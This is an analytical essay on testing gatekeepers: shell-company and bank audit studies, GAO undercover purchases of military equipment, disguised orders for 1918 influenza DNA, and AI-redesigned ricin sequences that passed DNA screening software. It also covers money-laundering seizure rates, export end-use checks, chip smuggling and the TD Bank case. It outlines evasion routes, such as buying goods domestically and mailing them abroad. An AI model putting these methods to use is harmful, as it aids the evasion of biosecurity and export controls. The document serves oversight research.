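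Someone who wants to hide money often starts with a shell company, which has no staff or business but can hold a bank account. Small firms called corporate service providers register these companies for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Under the Financial Action Task Force's standard, the authorities must be able to find a company's real owner. In practice, that usually depends on whether the provider asked for identity documents.

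In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman reported on 7,466 e-mails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. The e-mails came from 21 invented consultants who said they wanted to pay less tax, limit their liability and keep their business confidential. Each asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed.

The researchers varied how risky the customer appeared. The control customer came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. A second came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or Palestine who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions of the e-mail mentioned the international rules, threatened penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.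 The researchers assigned the e-mails to providers at random, so differences in the replies should reflect the e-mails and not the providers.

Of the providers that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification (a certified copy of a passport or similar document), including 22 percent that asked for no documents at all. For an extra $25, one firm offered to register a company anonymously for a possible terrorist financier.

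The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach to be offered a company without showing any documents. It is one divided by the share of all e-mails, including unanswered ones, that produced such an offer. The share was 8.4 percent in the international sample, for a count of 12, and 9.2 percent in a separate American sample, for a count of about 11.

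The table gives the international results for the three main types of customer, as percentages of the e-mails sent.

| Customer | No documents needed | Uncertified documents | Certified documents | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |

The apparent terrorist financier had a harder time, with a count of 18.5 compared with 11.5 for the control customer. The corruption signals made no difference to the count, which was 11.3. Providers asked these customers for certified documents less often than they asked the control customer, although international guidance calls for the opposite.

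Providers showed most of their caution toward the terrorism profile by not replying. Among those that did reply, 13 percent offered that customer a company without requiring documents, compared with 16 percent for the control customer. About a third asked for certified papers in each case. The two groups of providers differ, because the wariest may not have replied, but there is little sign that those that did reply checked the riskier customer more closely.

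Reminding providers of the rules had no clear effect, but mentioning the US tax authority cut offers without documents in the American sample from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. The evidence is mixed for Findley and colleagues' conclusion that a significant proportion of providers can be bribed. When the customer offered to pay extra, the share of providers asking for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, but offers without any documents also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent, a drop small enough to be chance.

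### Rich countries, poor countries and tax havens

Untraceable companies were easiest to get in the rich countries that had done most to write the rules. On average, a customer had to approach 7.8 providers in developed countries before one offered such a company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without asking for identity documents. Since poorer countries did better than rich ones, Findley and colleagues argue that rich countries lacked the will to enforce the rules, rather than the means.

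American providers did especially badly. About a quarter of them replied, and 41.5 percent of those asked for no documents, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Ten of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified identification. But the United States did not license or regulate these firms, so many of them ignored an international standard without breaking any rule that American officials would enforce.

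Providers in several countries that did regulate them had nearly perfect records of checking identity. Countries were not randomly assigned to regulate providers, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Still, small firms in Jersey checked identity consistently, which suggests that small firms can manage it.

Providers probably left most of the e-mails unanswered for reasons unrelated to risk. If they had been ignoring customers they distrusted, the system would have been more effective than it appeared. To check this, the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to the firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than 90 percent ignored that too. However, the terrorism profile received fewer replies than the others, and that difference probably did reflect concern about risk.

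The researchers did not buy any companies, since signing the papers in a false name would have been a crime. The study may therefore overstate the problem, because a provider that asked for nothing in its first e-mails might have asked for a passport later. It may also understate the problem, because it counted a provider as compliant as soon as the provider asked for certified documents, and the researchers did not send forged passports to test whether providers would notice.

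People have completed a few real purchases. In *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, Sharman (2010) described his attempts to set up companies without proving his identity and then to open bank accounts for them. A journalist from the US public radio network NPR repeated the exercise in 2012 with one company in Belize and one in Delaware. According to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, the Belize firm checked the buyer's identity and the Delaware firm asked no questions. Two purchases are weak evidence by themselves, but they match the pattern in the e-mails.

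### The same test ten years later

The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many governments tightened their laws on company ownership. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compare the two rounds in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* Offers without documents rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, and the count fell from about 11 to 10. Requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, but refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent.

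These changes are too small to prove that the checks got worse, especially since the two groups of providers differed. The second search for firms was more thorough, and some of the original firms had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm at the center of the Panama Papers leak. But the tests should have revealed any large improvement, and they found none.

One possible reason is that the main reform of the decade, the public register of owners, did not require proof. The British register, for example, accepted an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Such a register gives investigators a name to start from, but it doesn't require firms that sell companies to check anyone's passport.

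The paper also compares the first round's results with a database of each jurisdiction's laws in 2010. Places with stricter laws tended to have more compliant providers. The authors call the relationship relatively strong, but the laws accounted for only 17 percent of the variation (an r² of 0.17), and the United States was the most important outlier. Laws seem to have some influence on what providers do, but they don't reliably predict compliance in any one country.

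### Asking a bank for an account

A shell company is much more useful with a bank account, and banks have more duties and closer supervision than the firms that sell companies. The same three researchers also tested banks, this time using real companies because lying to a bank can be a crime. They found e-mail addresses for about 5,000 banks on the international payments network and approached each one three times, at least three months apart (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021, *Behavioral Institutionalism*). They also approached about 7,000 firms that arrange bank accounts for clients.

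The risk now came mainly from where the company was registered. The low-risk companies were in Australia and New Zealand, the tax-haven companies in the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, and the companies with a corruption risk in Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh. For terrorism risk, the researchers used a trust in Pakistan and a Pakistani company whose registration was still pending two years later. They also varied the wording of the e-mails, some of which insisted that the owner's identity stay secret. The amount of business the company reported varied too, and was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

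Banks answered 22.7 percent of 15,563 approaches. Pakistani customers and those who insisted on secrecy got fewer replies and more refusals, but the other signals had little effect. Banks responded to the most obvious risks by turning customers away, and seldom asked for more evidence. The amount of money made no difference, which counts against the idea that banks knowingly overlook risk when the fees are high.

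The researchers think bank staff were following scripts, meaning standard procedures they apply to every inquiry. That would explain why the banks were indifferent to money as well as risk. Before publishing the results, the researchers described the experiment to 116 scholars of international political economy, who predicted that banks would be much more sensitive to risk than they were.

Accounts of the result differ somewhat in how strongly they state it. The 2021 draft describes banks as "remarkably insensitive to risk". In their summary of the published article, *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman write that banks differentiated only marginally, if at all. *Global Experiment*, a summary on a political science teaching site, calls the banks moderately responsive but the effects small. All three descriptions are consistent with banks noticing a glaring risk but otherwise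 treating everyone alike.

About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents didn't specify that the documents had to be the owner's. The e-mails came from research assistants who represented the companies but did not own them, and the banks or agents that sent these replies would have accepted the assistant's passport. Professional stand-ins, known as nominees, serve as directors of hundreds of companies at a time, and checking a nominee's passport does not tell a bank who controls the money.

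An e-mail exchange is only the first step in opening an account. The employee who answers inquiries may know less than the compliance staff who decide, and some banks that seemed relaxed might have asked hard questions later. Further checks would also have found nothing wrong, because the companies really belonged to one of the researchers, an academic who had told the truth about his income. The experiment is good evidence that banks' first response hardly varies with risk, but much weaker evidence that a terrorist could have opened the account.

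### Sensitive equipment by mail order

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, went further and took delivery of the goods it ordered. Between May 2008 and June 2009, its investigators used a false company with a website and a rented mailbox to order sensitive equipment from American manufacturers and distributors. Kutz, the head of GAO's special investigations, presented the results to a congressional subcommittee in *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (2009).

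The investigators obtained 11 kinds of equipment, including a night-vision scope, an engine-monitoring computer for the F-16 fighter, a sensor suitable for guided bombs, and a high-voltage switch that has medical uses but can also detonate a nuclear weapon. They did not buy a twelfth item, an oscilloscope, because it cost more than $7,500, but the distributor confirmed that they could have bought it without any verification. Seven of the items had already featured in criminal cases over illegal exports.

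In four of the 12 cases, the seller asked for little more than a name, an address and payment. One of these sellers had a policy of asking for military identification but didn't follow it. In the other eight, the seller asked for more, such as a signed statement about how the item would be used, a driver's license or a military identity card. The investigators supplied false information or papers each time, and no seller caught them. One distributor ran a public-records check on the invented buyer and saw nothing suspicious. Another signed up the false company as a dealer, which would have let it order night-vision scopes in quantity.

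The sellers were not breaking the law. Export rules applied to shipments abroad, and a company had no duty to investigate an apparently American buyer unless it knew, or had reason to know, that the item would leave the country. A list of red flags, such as the Commerce Department's, offers little protection against a buyer who is careful not to raise any. One manufacturer said that the order had raised none of the department's red flags, and Kutz agreed.

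GAO then tested whether it could send the items out of the country. With the manufacturers' help, it obtained non-working copies of some of them and mailed these in plain boxes to a country known as a transit point for smuggled technology. The local police there were expecting them. The boxes left the United States without inspection. American officials were not surprised and told GAO that they couldn't search every parcel and traveler leaving the country.

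The 12 cases were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They are also 17 years old, and it is unclear from them how the same companies would have treated a foreign customer. But they show how someone could avoid the foreign-customer checks by buying inside the country and posting the goods abroad.

GAO later used a fictitious company again to investigate websites that sell military-grade electronics, testing the goods rather than the checks on buyers. The investigators bought 13 rare or obsolete parts, and all seven they had examined by the time Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on the investigation were suspected counterfeits.

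### Fragments of the 1918 influenza virus

In October 2023, researchers led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested 38 DNA suppliers by ordering fragments related to the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), 36 of them shipped the fragments. One supplier asked for evidence that a biosafety authority had approved the work.

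Esvelt's group lightly disguised its orders. A news article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center quotes the group's conclusion that "nearly all" the screening practices in use that month failed to reject the disguised orders. Together, the suppliers sent all the genetic material needed to recreate the virus. The researchers also obtained the material for the toxin ricin.

Membership of the manufacturers' consortium made almost no difference. Of its 13 members in the test, 12 shipped (92 percent), as did 24 of the 25 other suppliers (96 percent). One more refusal in either group would have changed that comparison, so the test can't show which group did better, but it does show that failures weren't confined to suppliers outside the consortium. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt stresses that his laboratory succeeded even with companies that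 check orders for hazardous sequences.

The suppliers, like GAO's sellers, had broken no law. As Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee, anyone may legally buy enough DNA to make the 1918 virus as long as it comes in pieces, although the virus is on the government's list of regulated pathogens. He said the companies don't want to sell dangerous DNA to unauthorized people, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

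The industry supports stricter rules, according to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group. This fits with the large manufacturers' endorsement of a screening law.

This is stronger evidence than an e-mailed offer because the fragments were actually delivered. However, each supplier was tested with only one kind of disguise, and turning the fragments into a virus would take further work. The results also reflect suppliers' checks in October 2023, before the consortium's 2024 protocol and the White House policy of November 2026. NIST's planned test orders should show whether suppliers have improved since.

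### Screening software and redesigned proteins

Checking the customer is of little use if the screening software doesn't recognize a dangerous order. Also in October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker tested whether AI could get past such software. AI design tools can propose a protein whose building blocks differ from those of a known toxin but which may still work the same way. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the three researchers used AI to generate alternative versions of ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, where virtually all of them passed screening.

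When they brought the paper to a workshop that month, the official in charge of biosecurity at the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it. The full study came out in *Science* two years later, after companies had a chance to repair their software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test in which thousands of redesigned sequences went undetected. After this test, the researchers worked with four companies to develop and test patches, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website.

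After the repairs, the software caught 97 percent of the sequences that the researchers considered most dangerous, the engineering news site GlobalSpec reported. That is a large improvement, but the figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier one, which was for versions of a single toxin.

Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. A computer model may predict that a redesigned toxin keeps its shape when the real molecule would not be toxic. If many of the designs are harmless, the original gap was less dangerous than it looked, and so is the remaining 3 percent. According to an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, current software looks for known proteins of concern, but companies will at some point have to recognize harmful proteins that nobody has seen before, which is a harder problem.

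This test examined software with the companies' cooperation, and nobody had to deceive their staff. The researchers could therefore try thousands of sequences, find a specific fault and measure how well the repair worked. The MIT orders tested the whole process, including the staff, but 38 orders were too few to pinpoint which part failed.

### Not asking, and believing the answer

The providers in *Global Shell Games* that failed outright did not ask customers for identification. That failure is easy to fix, and the regulated firms in Jersey and the Cayman Islands had largely fixed it. In GAO's purchases, most sellers did ask for information but accepted the false documents they were given. The two tests complement each other because only GAO's relied on false documents. Together they suggest that a rule requiring gatekeepers to ask will stop customers who are unwilling to lie, but few others.

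Banks made a different mistake when they asked for a passport without saying whose. A bank can correct this by changing a form, but it then has to establish that the person named is the owner, which a passport doesn't prove.

If a DNA supplier's software misses a dangerous order, the order never reaches the legitimacy check. Better software should therefore lead staff to ask customers more questions, but neither DNA study measured how well staff would judge the answers. The GAO cases are not encouraging, since even a seller who searched public records learned nothing useful about a fictitious person. A supplier would do better if it could confirm a project with someone who knows about it, such as the laboratory's biosafety officer, using contact details that the customer did not provide.

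All of these tests ended at delivery or earlier, so none measured how well gatekeepers monitor customers afterward. This matters most for banks, which may still catch a wrongly accepted customer through later payments.

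## Estimates of how much gets through

Undercover tests of individual sellers can't give the evasion rate for a whole regime. For criminal money, researchers have tried to estimate it by dividing what the authorities seize by an estimate of what criminals earn. For exports, officials publish how many recipients they inspect and what they find. Nobody has a comparable figure for DNA.

### Dividing seizures by criminal earnings

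The best-known figure comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Pietschmann and Walker (2011), in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, concluded that the authorities seize or freeze probably around 0.2 percent of the money that criminals launder through the financial system. The calculation is short:

$3.1 billion seized ÷ $1.6 trillion laundered ≈ 0.2 percent

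The numerator comes from American government data on seizures linked to money laundering, for 2010 or the latest year available. The data cover 38 of the 62 countries examined, and North America accounts for more than 80 percent of the recorded seizures. Other countries probably seized money that isn't in the data, but total seizures would have to be five times larger for the ratio to reach even 1 percent.

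The denominator is much less certain. Pietschmann and Walker combined earlier studies and estimated that crime earned about $2.1 trillion in 2009, of which $1.6 trillion, or 2.7 percent of world economic output (range 2.1 to 4 percent), was available for laundering. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as crime. Counting only drug trafficking and other cross-border organized crime lowers the amount available for laundering to $580 billion, and the same seizures would be about 0.5 percent of it. Including tax and customs offenses could raise the total above 5 percent of world output.

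Their more detailed work on cocaine shows how many assumptions go into such a total. They estimated worldwide retail sales at $85 billion and subtracted about $1 billion for production costs, mostly payments to farmers, which left $84 billion in gross profit. From estimates of the number of traffickers and the structure of the market, they calculated that 92 percent of wholesalers' profit and 46 percent of retailers' profit was available for laundering, about $53 billion in total. The retail share is lower presumably because street dealers spend much of what they earn. A further model, based on how attractive each place is to launderers, predicted that $26 billion of the total would leave the country where the traffickers earned it. Pietschmann and Walker say that these assumptions still need testing, and that no method of measuring laundering is a "gold standard".

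Pietschmann and Walker also compare seizures of criminal money with seizures of drugs. Because the authorities seize more than 20 percent of the world's opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine, Pietschmann and Walker ask whether launderers are so much smarter than traffickers or whether something is wrong with the controls. Part of the answer may be that cocaine is illegal wherever the police find it, whereas they have to show where a bank balance came from.

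Ronald Pol reached an even lower figure in *Anti-money laundering* (2020). In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), he estimates that the rules help the authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, or 0.1 percent. His rate is lower than the UN's mainly because his estimate of criminal proceeds is nearly twice as large, while his estimate of the amount intercepted is almost the same. Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and that his findings can't be definitive, but he argues that the gap between the policy's aims and its results is huge.

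### Higher rates in Europe

European estimates are roughly ten times higher, though still low. Europol's *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023), a report by the EU's police agency, collected figures from 24 member states and found that they seized an average of at least €4.1 billion a year in 2020 and 2021. Nine criminal markets in the EU earned between €92 billion and €188 billion a year, so the share seized was between 2.2 and 4.4 percent.

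Europol then concludes that the true share is below 2 percent. It considers even €188 billion an underestimate, because one large operation led to the seizure of almost €900 million. That suspicion is reasonable, but the conclusion is a judgment. For €4.1 billion to be less than 2 percent, organized crime would have to earn more than €205 billion a year. The €4.1 billion is also a minimum, since some countries sent no figures. The €900 million seizure equals more than a fifth of an average year's total, so a single operation can noticeably change the annual rate.

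Estimates also depend on whether they count seizures, which are temporary, or confiscations, which are permanent. In Europol's earlier survey, covering 2010 to 2014, the authorities seized €2.4 billion a year out of an estimated €110 billion, or 2.2 percent, but confiscated half of that, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. A more recent paper by the Cypriot presidency of the EU put organized crime's income at €139 billion or more and the confiscation rate below 2 percent, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*.

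| Estimate | Seized or intercepted per year | Criminal money per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschmann and Walker, world, about 2010 | $3.1 billion | $1.6 trillion laundered | 0.2% |
| Pol, world, 2020 | About $3 billion | $3 trillion earned | 0.1% |
| Europol, EU, 2010–2014 | €2.4 billion, of which €1.2 billion confiscated | €110 billion earned | 2.2% seized, 1.1% confiscated |
| Europol, EU, 2020–2021 | At least €4.1 billion | €92–188 billion earned in nine markets | 2.2–4.4%; Europol concludes below 2% |

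Europol counted all kinds of criminal assets that the police seized, whereas the UN figure counted seizures connected with money laundering, so the European figures don't show that European banks are ten times better at catching launderers. The two Europol surveys can't show a trend either. Seizures nearly doubled between them, but Europol's estimate of the share seized fell from 2.2 percent to less than 2 percent because it had raised its estimate of what crime earned.

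Global totals are no better for measuring progress. In 1998 the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated laundering at 2 to 5 percent of world output, and *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (2026), a book review in the IMF's F&D Magazine, still uses that range. The reviewer takes this as a sign that governments have not meaningfully reduced laundering. But the range is so wide that laundering could have halved or doubled as a share of the economy and stayed within it. In *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?*, Levi, Reuter and Halliday argue that no credible estimate of the total exists for the world or any one country, and that a fall in the total therefore can't be used to test the rules.

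### What seizures don't count

Even an accurate seizure rate would be a poor measure of how well customer checks work. It leaves out launderers whom banks turn away, because there is nothing to seize, but includes cash that police find hidden in a car, even if no bank was involved. European authorities seized cash most often, followed by bank accounts and vehicles. The money in a seized bank account belongs to a customer who had already passed the bank's opening checks.

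Seizure figures also don't measure deterrence. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) object that estimates of 0.1 to 1.1 percent leave out the crimes people don't commit because the money would be hard to use, and the extra trouble and expense for those who go ahead. Europol provides some supporting evidence, reporting that closer supervision has made it harder to bring criminal money into ordinary banks and that more criminals have turned to underground banking. About 30 percent of criminal networks in the EU use professional launderers or underground banks, and the professionals charge 5 to 20 percent of the sum.

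Those fees are large compared with the seizures. A drug dealer who pays 10 percent to launder €1 million loses €100,000, while a seizure rate of 2 percent costs criminals an average of €20,000 for each €1 million they earn. If the rules cause these fees, they may cost criminals more than seizures do. But part of the fee pays for services criminals would want anyway, such as collecting cash in one country and paying it out in another, and nobody knows what the fee would be without the rules.

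Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. They blame both governments and banks. The United States, for example, pressed poorer countries to adopt the rules but left its own lawyers and real estate agents out of important parts of them, which gives launderers a way around the banks. This finding seriously weakens the claim that the rules deter crime, but it is weaker evidence that they fail to, because the data are too poor to reveal a moderate effect. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, likewise say the American system appears far from effective, though they acknowledge that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

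### Are suspicious activity reports useful?

The evidence is better on whether banks' reports help investigators. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), Nazzari and Reuter found that American suspicious activity reports frequently support cases against drug traffickers, human smugglers and other criminals who launder large sums. The reports add details about a suspect's activities or corroborate other evidence. Europol says that such reports often lead to criminal investigations of corruption.

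The number of reports that banks file is a poor measure of this benefit. A bank that fears its examiners may report every odd payment, which raises the count and gives investigators more to read. Another bank may file few reports because it has few criminal customers, or because its staff aren't looking. The share of reports that start a case is a better measure, but it misses some useful reports. A report that confirms what detectives already suspect starts no case, and one that seems useless when filed may help identify a suspect's accomplice years later.

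Banks' reports may therefore be worth having even if almost all criminal money gets through, because they give investigators leads. A seizure rate measures only how well the system stops the money. Similarly, a fine-tuning company's customer records could help an investigation after its checks have failed to stop someone.

### Inspections of exports to China and Hong Kong

Export controls have no widely used equivalent of the seizure rate. BIS reported 232 seizures and 705 detentions of goods in fiscal year 2025, but it did not estimate how many illegal shipments there were. The available figures come from end-use checks on the recipients of exports.

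The most thorough recent account is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, American companies made 9,349,553 exports to China and Hong Kong, and BIS selected 642 of them, about one in 14,600, for a check after shipment. The number of checks per year ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023.

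The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in BIS's case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. The exports in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million. Without them, BIS checked at most 619 exports, or about one in 15,100.

Officers had visited the recipient in most of the other 76 open cases, but staff had not finished rating the results. Half of these cases had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, BIS failed in 13 cases to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on its internal watch list, which triggers closer scrutiny of their future license applications, and in five cases it failed to open a preliminary investigation. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because BIS's software doesn't alert anyone to overdue checks.

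The 0.007 percent figure makes the coverage look worse than it is. BIS raised this objection in its response to another audit, noting that most American exports are outside its authority and that many, such as farm products, pose no security risk. If only one in a hundred exports to China and Hong Kong deserved BIS's attention, the 642 selected checks would cover about 0.7 percent of those. The audit doesn't give the number of sensitive exports, so the relevant coverage rate is unknown. It is probably still low, and the unfinished checks are a problem however many exports were sensitive.

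### Checks related to Russia and Belarus

The other audit covers the first two years of strict controls on Russia and Belarus. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026), BIS carried out 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, mainly related to those countries. Because BIS refuses licenses for sensitive goods to Russia and Belarus, its staff concentrated on shipments to other places from which a buyer might send the goods on.

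BIS rated 544 checks favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. An unfavorable rating means officers found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to somebody else. An unverified rating means they couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it. BIS defended its work by noting that almost 20 percent of the checks were "non-favorable", but that figure combines unfavorable and unverified ratings, and officers found signs of a violation in only 5.6 percent of checks.

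An unverified company that has vanished from its Hong Kong address may have been a front for a Russian buyer, or it may have gone bankrupt. Between 38 and 132 of the 676 recipients may therefore have broken the rules, depending on how many of the unverified ones did. The number could be even higher if some recipients deceived officers into rating them favorable.

The auditors also found that BIS staff chose shipments to check in different ways. One looked at exports from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most didn't say whether they used the agency's targeting guidelines, and one was unfamiliar with them. Staff searched millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. Of 157 checks the auditors examined closely, 111 lacked supporting documents in the case system. Staff later supplied documents for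 79 of these but could find none for seven, not even the officer's summary of the visit.

These weaknesses make it hard to interpret changes over time. The unfavorable rate rose from 1.1 percent in 2022 to 7.2 percent in 2023, while the number of checks nearly tripled. More companies may have been diverting goods to Russia, or BIS may have become better at choosing whom to visit, but the figures don't show which.

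In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before shipment, when BIS could still have stopped the goods from leaving. The other 1,786 took place after shipment, so at best they could reveal a violation for BIS to investigate and help it prevent the next one.

### The State Department's checks on arms exports

The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other military equipment, and checks some of the recipients under a program called Blue Lantern. In fiscal year 2025 it closed more than 350 cases and rated 27 percent of them unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The year before, it rated 123 of 341 cases unfavorable, or 36 percent. In 2022 it rated 67 of 226 unfavorable, or 30 percent, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

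| Program and fiscal year | Checks completed or closed | Unfavorable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, Russia and Belarus, 2022 | 174 | 2 (1.1%) | 29 (16.7%) |
| BIS, Russia and Belarus, 2023 | 502 | 36 (7.2%) | 65 (12.9%) |
| Blue Lantern, 2022 | 226 | 67 (30%) | No separate figure |
| Blue Lantern, 2024 | 341 | 123 (36%) | No separate figure |
| Blue Lantern, 2025 | More than 350 | 27% | No separate figure |

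Blue Lantern rates a case unfavorable if the foreign company refuses to cooperate or officials can't confirm that it exists, whereas BIS would normally rate such a case unverified. The difference in unfavorable rates therefore doesn't necessarily mean that arms buyers are less honest than buyers of dual-use goods. It is fairer to compare Blue Lantern's rate with BIS's unfavorable and unverified rates combined, which came to about 20 percent.

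Few of the unfavorable results involve proof that weapons were diverted. Refusal to cooperate was the most common cause in 2025, with 55 cases. In 2024, 22 cases involved a party missing from the license and 11 involved inadequate storage, which is a reason for concern but doesn't show that weapons were diverted. Only four involved unauthorized re-export or transfer.

Regional rates are even less reliable because they rest on few checks. In South and Central Asia, the unfavorable rate rose from 16.7 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. The region accounted for only about 2 percent of the 292 checks begun in 2024, or roughly six, so a single unfavorable result would give a rate of 16.7 percent.

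### Why these are not evasion rates

The Federation of American Scientists has described Blue Lantern as a targeted program that examines suspicious license requests and reports of misuse. In 2025 the State Department reviewed more than 173,000 matches between names on applications and its watch list, but began only about 390 checks. The 27 percent unfavorable rate therefore probably overstates the problem among all licensed exports.

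Better targeting also raises the unfavorable rate, so a high rate can mean both that inspectors choose their checks well and that many buyers are suspect. BIS cited its 20 percent unfavorable rate as evidence that its checks work. The rate shows that staff found some suspicious recipients, but not how many they missed.

A random sample would help BIS estimate how many controlled shipments are diverted. If it checked 300 at random and found that none had been diverted, it could be about 95 percent confident, by a standard rule of thumb, that fewer than 1 percent of all such shipments had been, provided its officers could recognize a diversion. BIS does about six times that many checks each year, so it could use 300 of them for this, though it would then inspect fewer of the buyers it suspects. A company that hosts fine-tuned models could sample training jobs at random more cheaply, because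 it can review them without sending anyone abroad.

Even a perfect sample of declared exports would miss goods that smugglers never declare.

### AI chips sent through other countries

AI chip smugglers can evade the official counts by declaring a false destination. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. If the paperwork named Southeast Asian buyers, as the charges suggest, a check of recorded American exports to China could not have found the servers.

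If the charges are true, this scheme alone sets a minimum for the value of smuggled AI hardware. The number of chips depends on the assumed price. At $40,000 per processor, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy 62,500 processors, but at $60,000 it would buy about 42,000. Adding up known cases cannot give the total because it leaves out smugglers who have not been caught.

An analyst could estimate the total number of smuggled chips, including those never detected, from either end of the route. One way is to count restricted chips in Chinese data centers and resale markets, which risks counting the same chips twice or missing private sales. The other is to take the number of chips sold to countries along the smuggling routes and subtract those that lawful buyers there can account for.

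The subtraction is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a region buys one million chips and an analyst can trace 900,000 of them to lawful use, give or take 5 percent. The number missing is then between 55,000 and 145,000, so the highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest. Some of the missing chips might also be in warehouses, or in local data centers the analyst doesn't know about. Any estimate of smuggled chips should therefore come with a wide range.

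### DNA orders

No one has estimated how much dangerous DNA reaches people who shouldn't have it, mainly because there are few known attempts to buy it for harmful purposes. If only one such attempt occurs in ten years, the evasion rate for that decade will be either 0 or 100 percent, and neither figure would help much in predicting whether the next attempt will succeed.

Nobody knows what share of orders goes to suppliers outside the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, some of which may not screen at all. The MIT researchers' test of 38 suppliers doesn't measure that share, because it weighted every supplier equally regardless of how many orders each one handles.

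The new White House policy should provide some of the missing data. Federal authorities could count the flagged orders they receive and find out how many came from customers without a good reason for ordering. Together with NIST's test orders, these counts would give a much better idea of how well certified suppliers screen, but not of how many orders go to other suppliers.

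## Enforcement cases that show how the checks were passed

Court records can show what people inside a company knew about a customer and why they kept serving it. Three recent American cases are unusually well documented. TD Bank admitted in 2024 that it had not monitored most of its customers' transactions. Cadence Design Systems admitted in 2025 that it had sold chip-design tools to an export-restricted Chinese university that used another name. Prosecutors also allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two associates diverted AI servers to China. One of the associates has pleaded guilty, and the co-founder denies the charges.

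### TD Bank and the transactions nobody looked at

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to break anti-money-laundering laws, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The details come from the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true.

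Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's monitoring software did not check 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value, or $18.3 trillion. It excluded domestic clearinghouse transfers (the electronic payments Americans use for wages and bills), most checks, and transfers between two TD accounts. Most of this money was presumably legitimate, but investigators traced at least $671 million in laundered money through the bank's accounts.

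TD began narrowing its monitoring in 2008 and never systematically reviewed the decision. Employees proposed covering the unmonitored payments, but the bank did not adopt their proposals. From 2014 to late 2022 it added no rules for spotting suspicious behavior and removed at least nine. It did not monitor payments through Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, for almost three years after it began offering the service. It then extended two rules written for wire transfers to cover them. Those rules flagged deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days, but TD capped a customer's Zelle payments at $10,000 in 30 days, so the rules caught practically nothing.

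The main reason was that senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year. The two executives in charge of anti-money-laundering work praised themselves for doing so in their self-assessments. TD spent less on this work in the United States in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose about 26 percent over that period. At a budget meeting in 2019, managers listed monitoring projects they could postpone to save money, and the bank never completed two of them.

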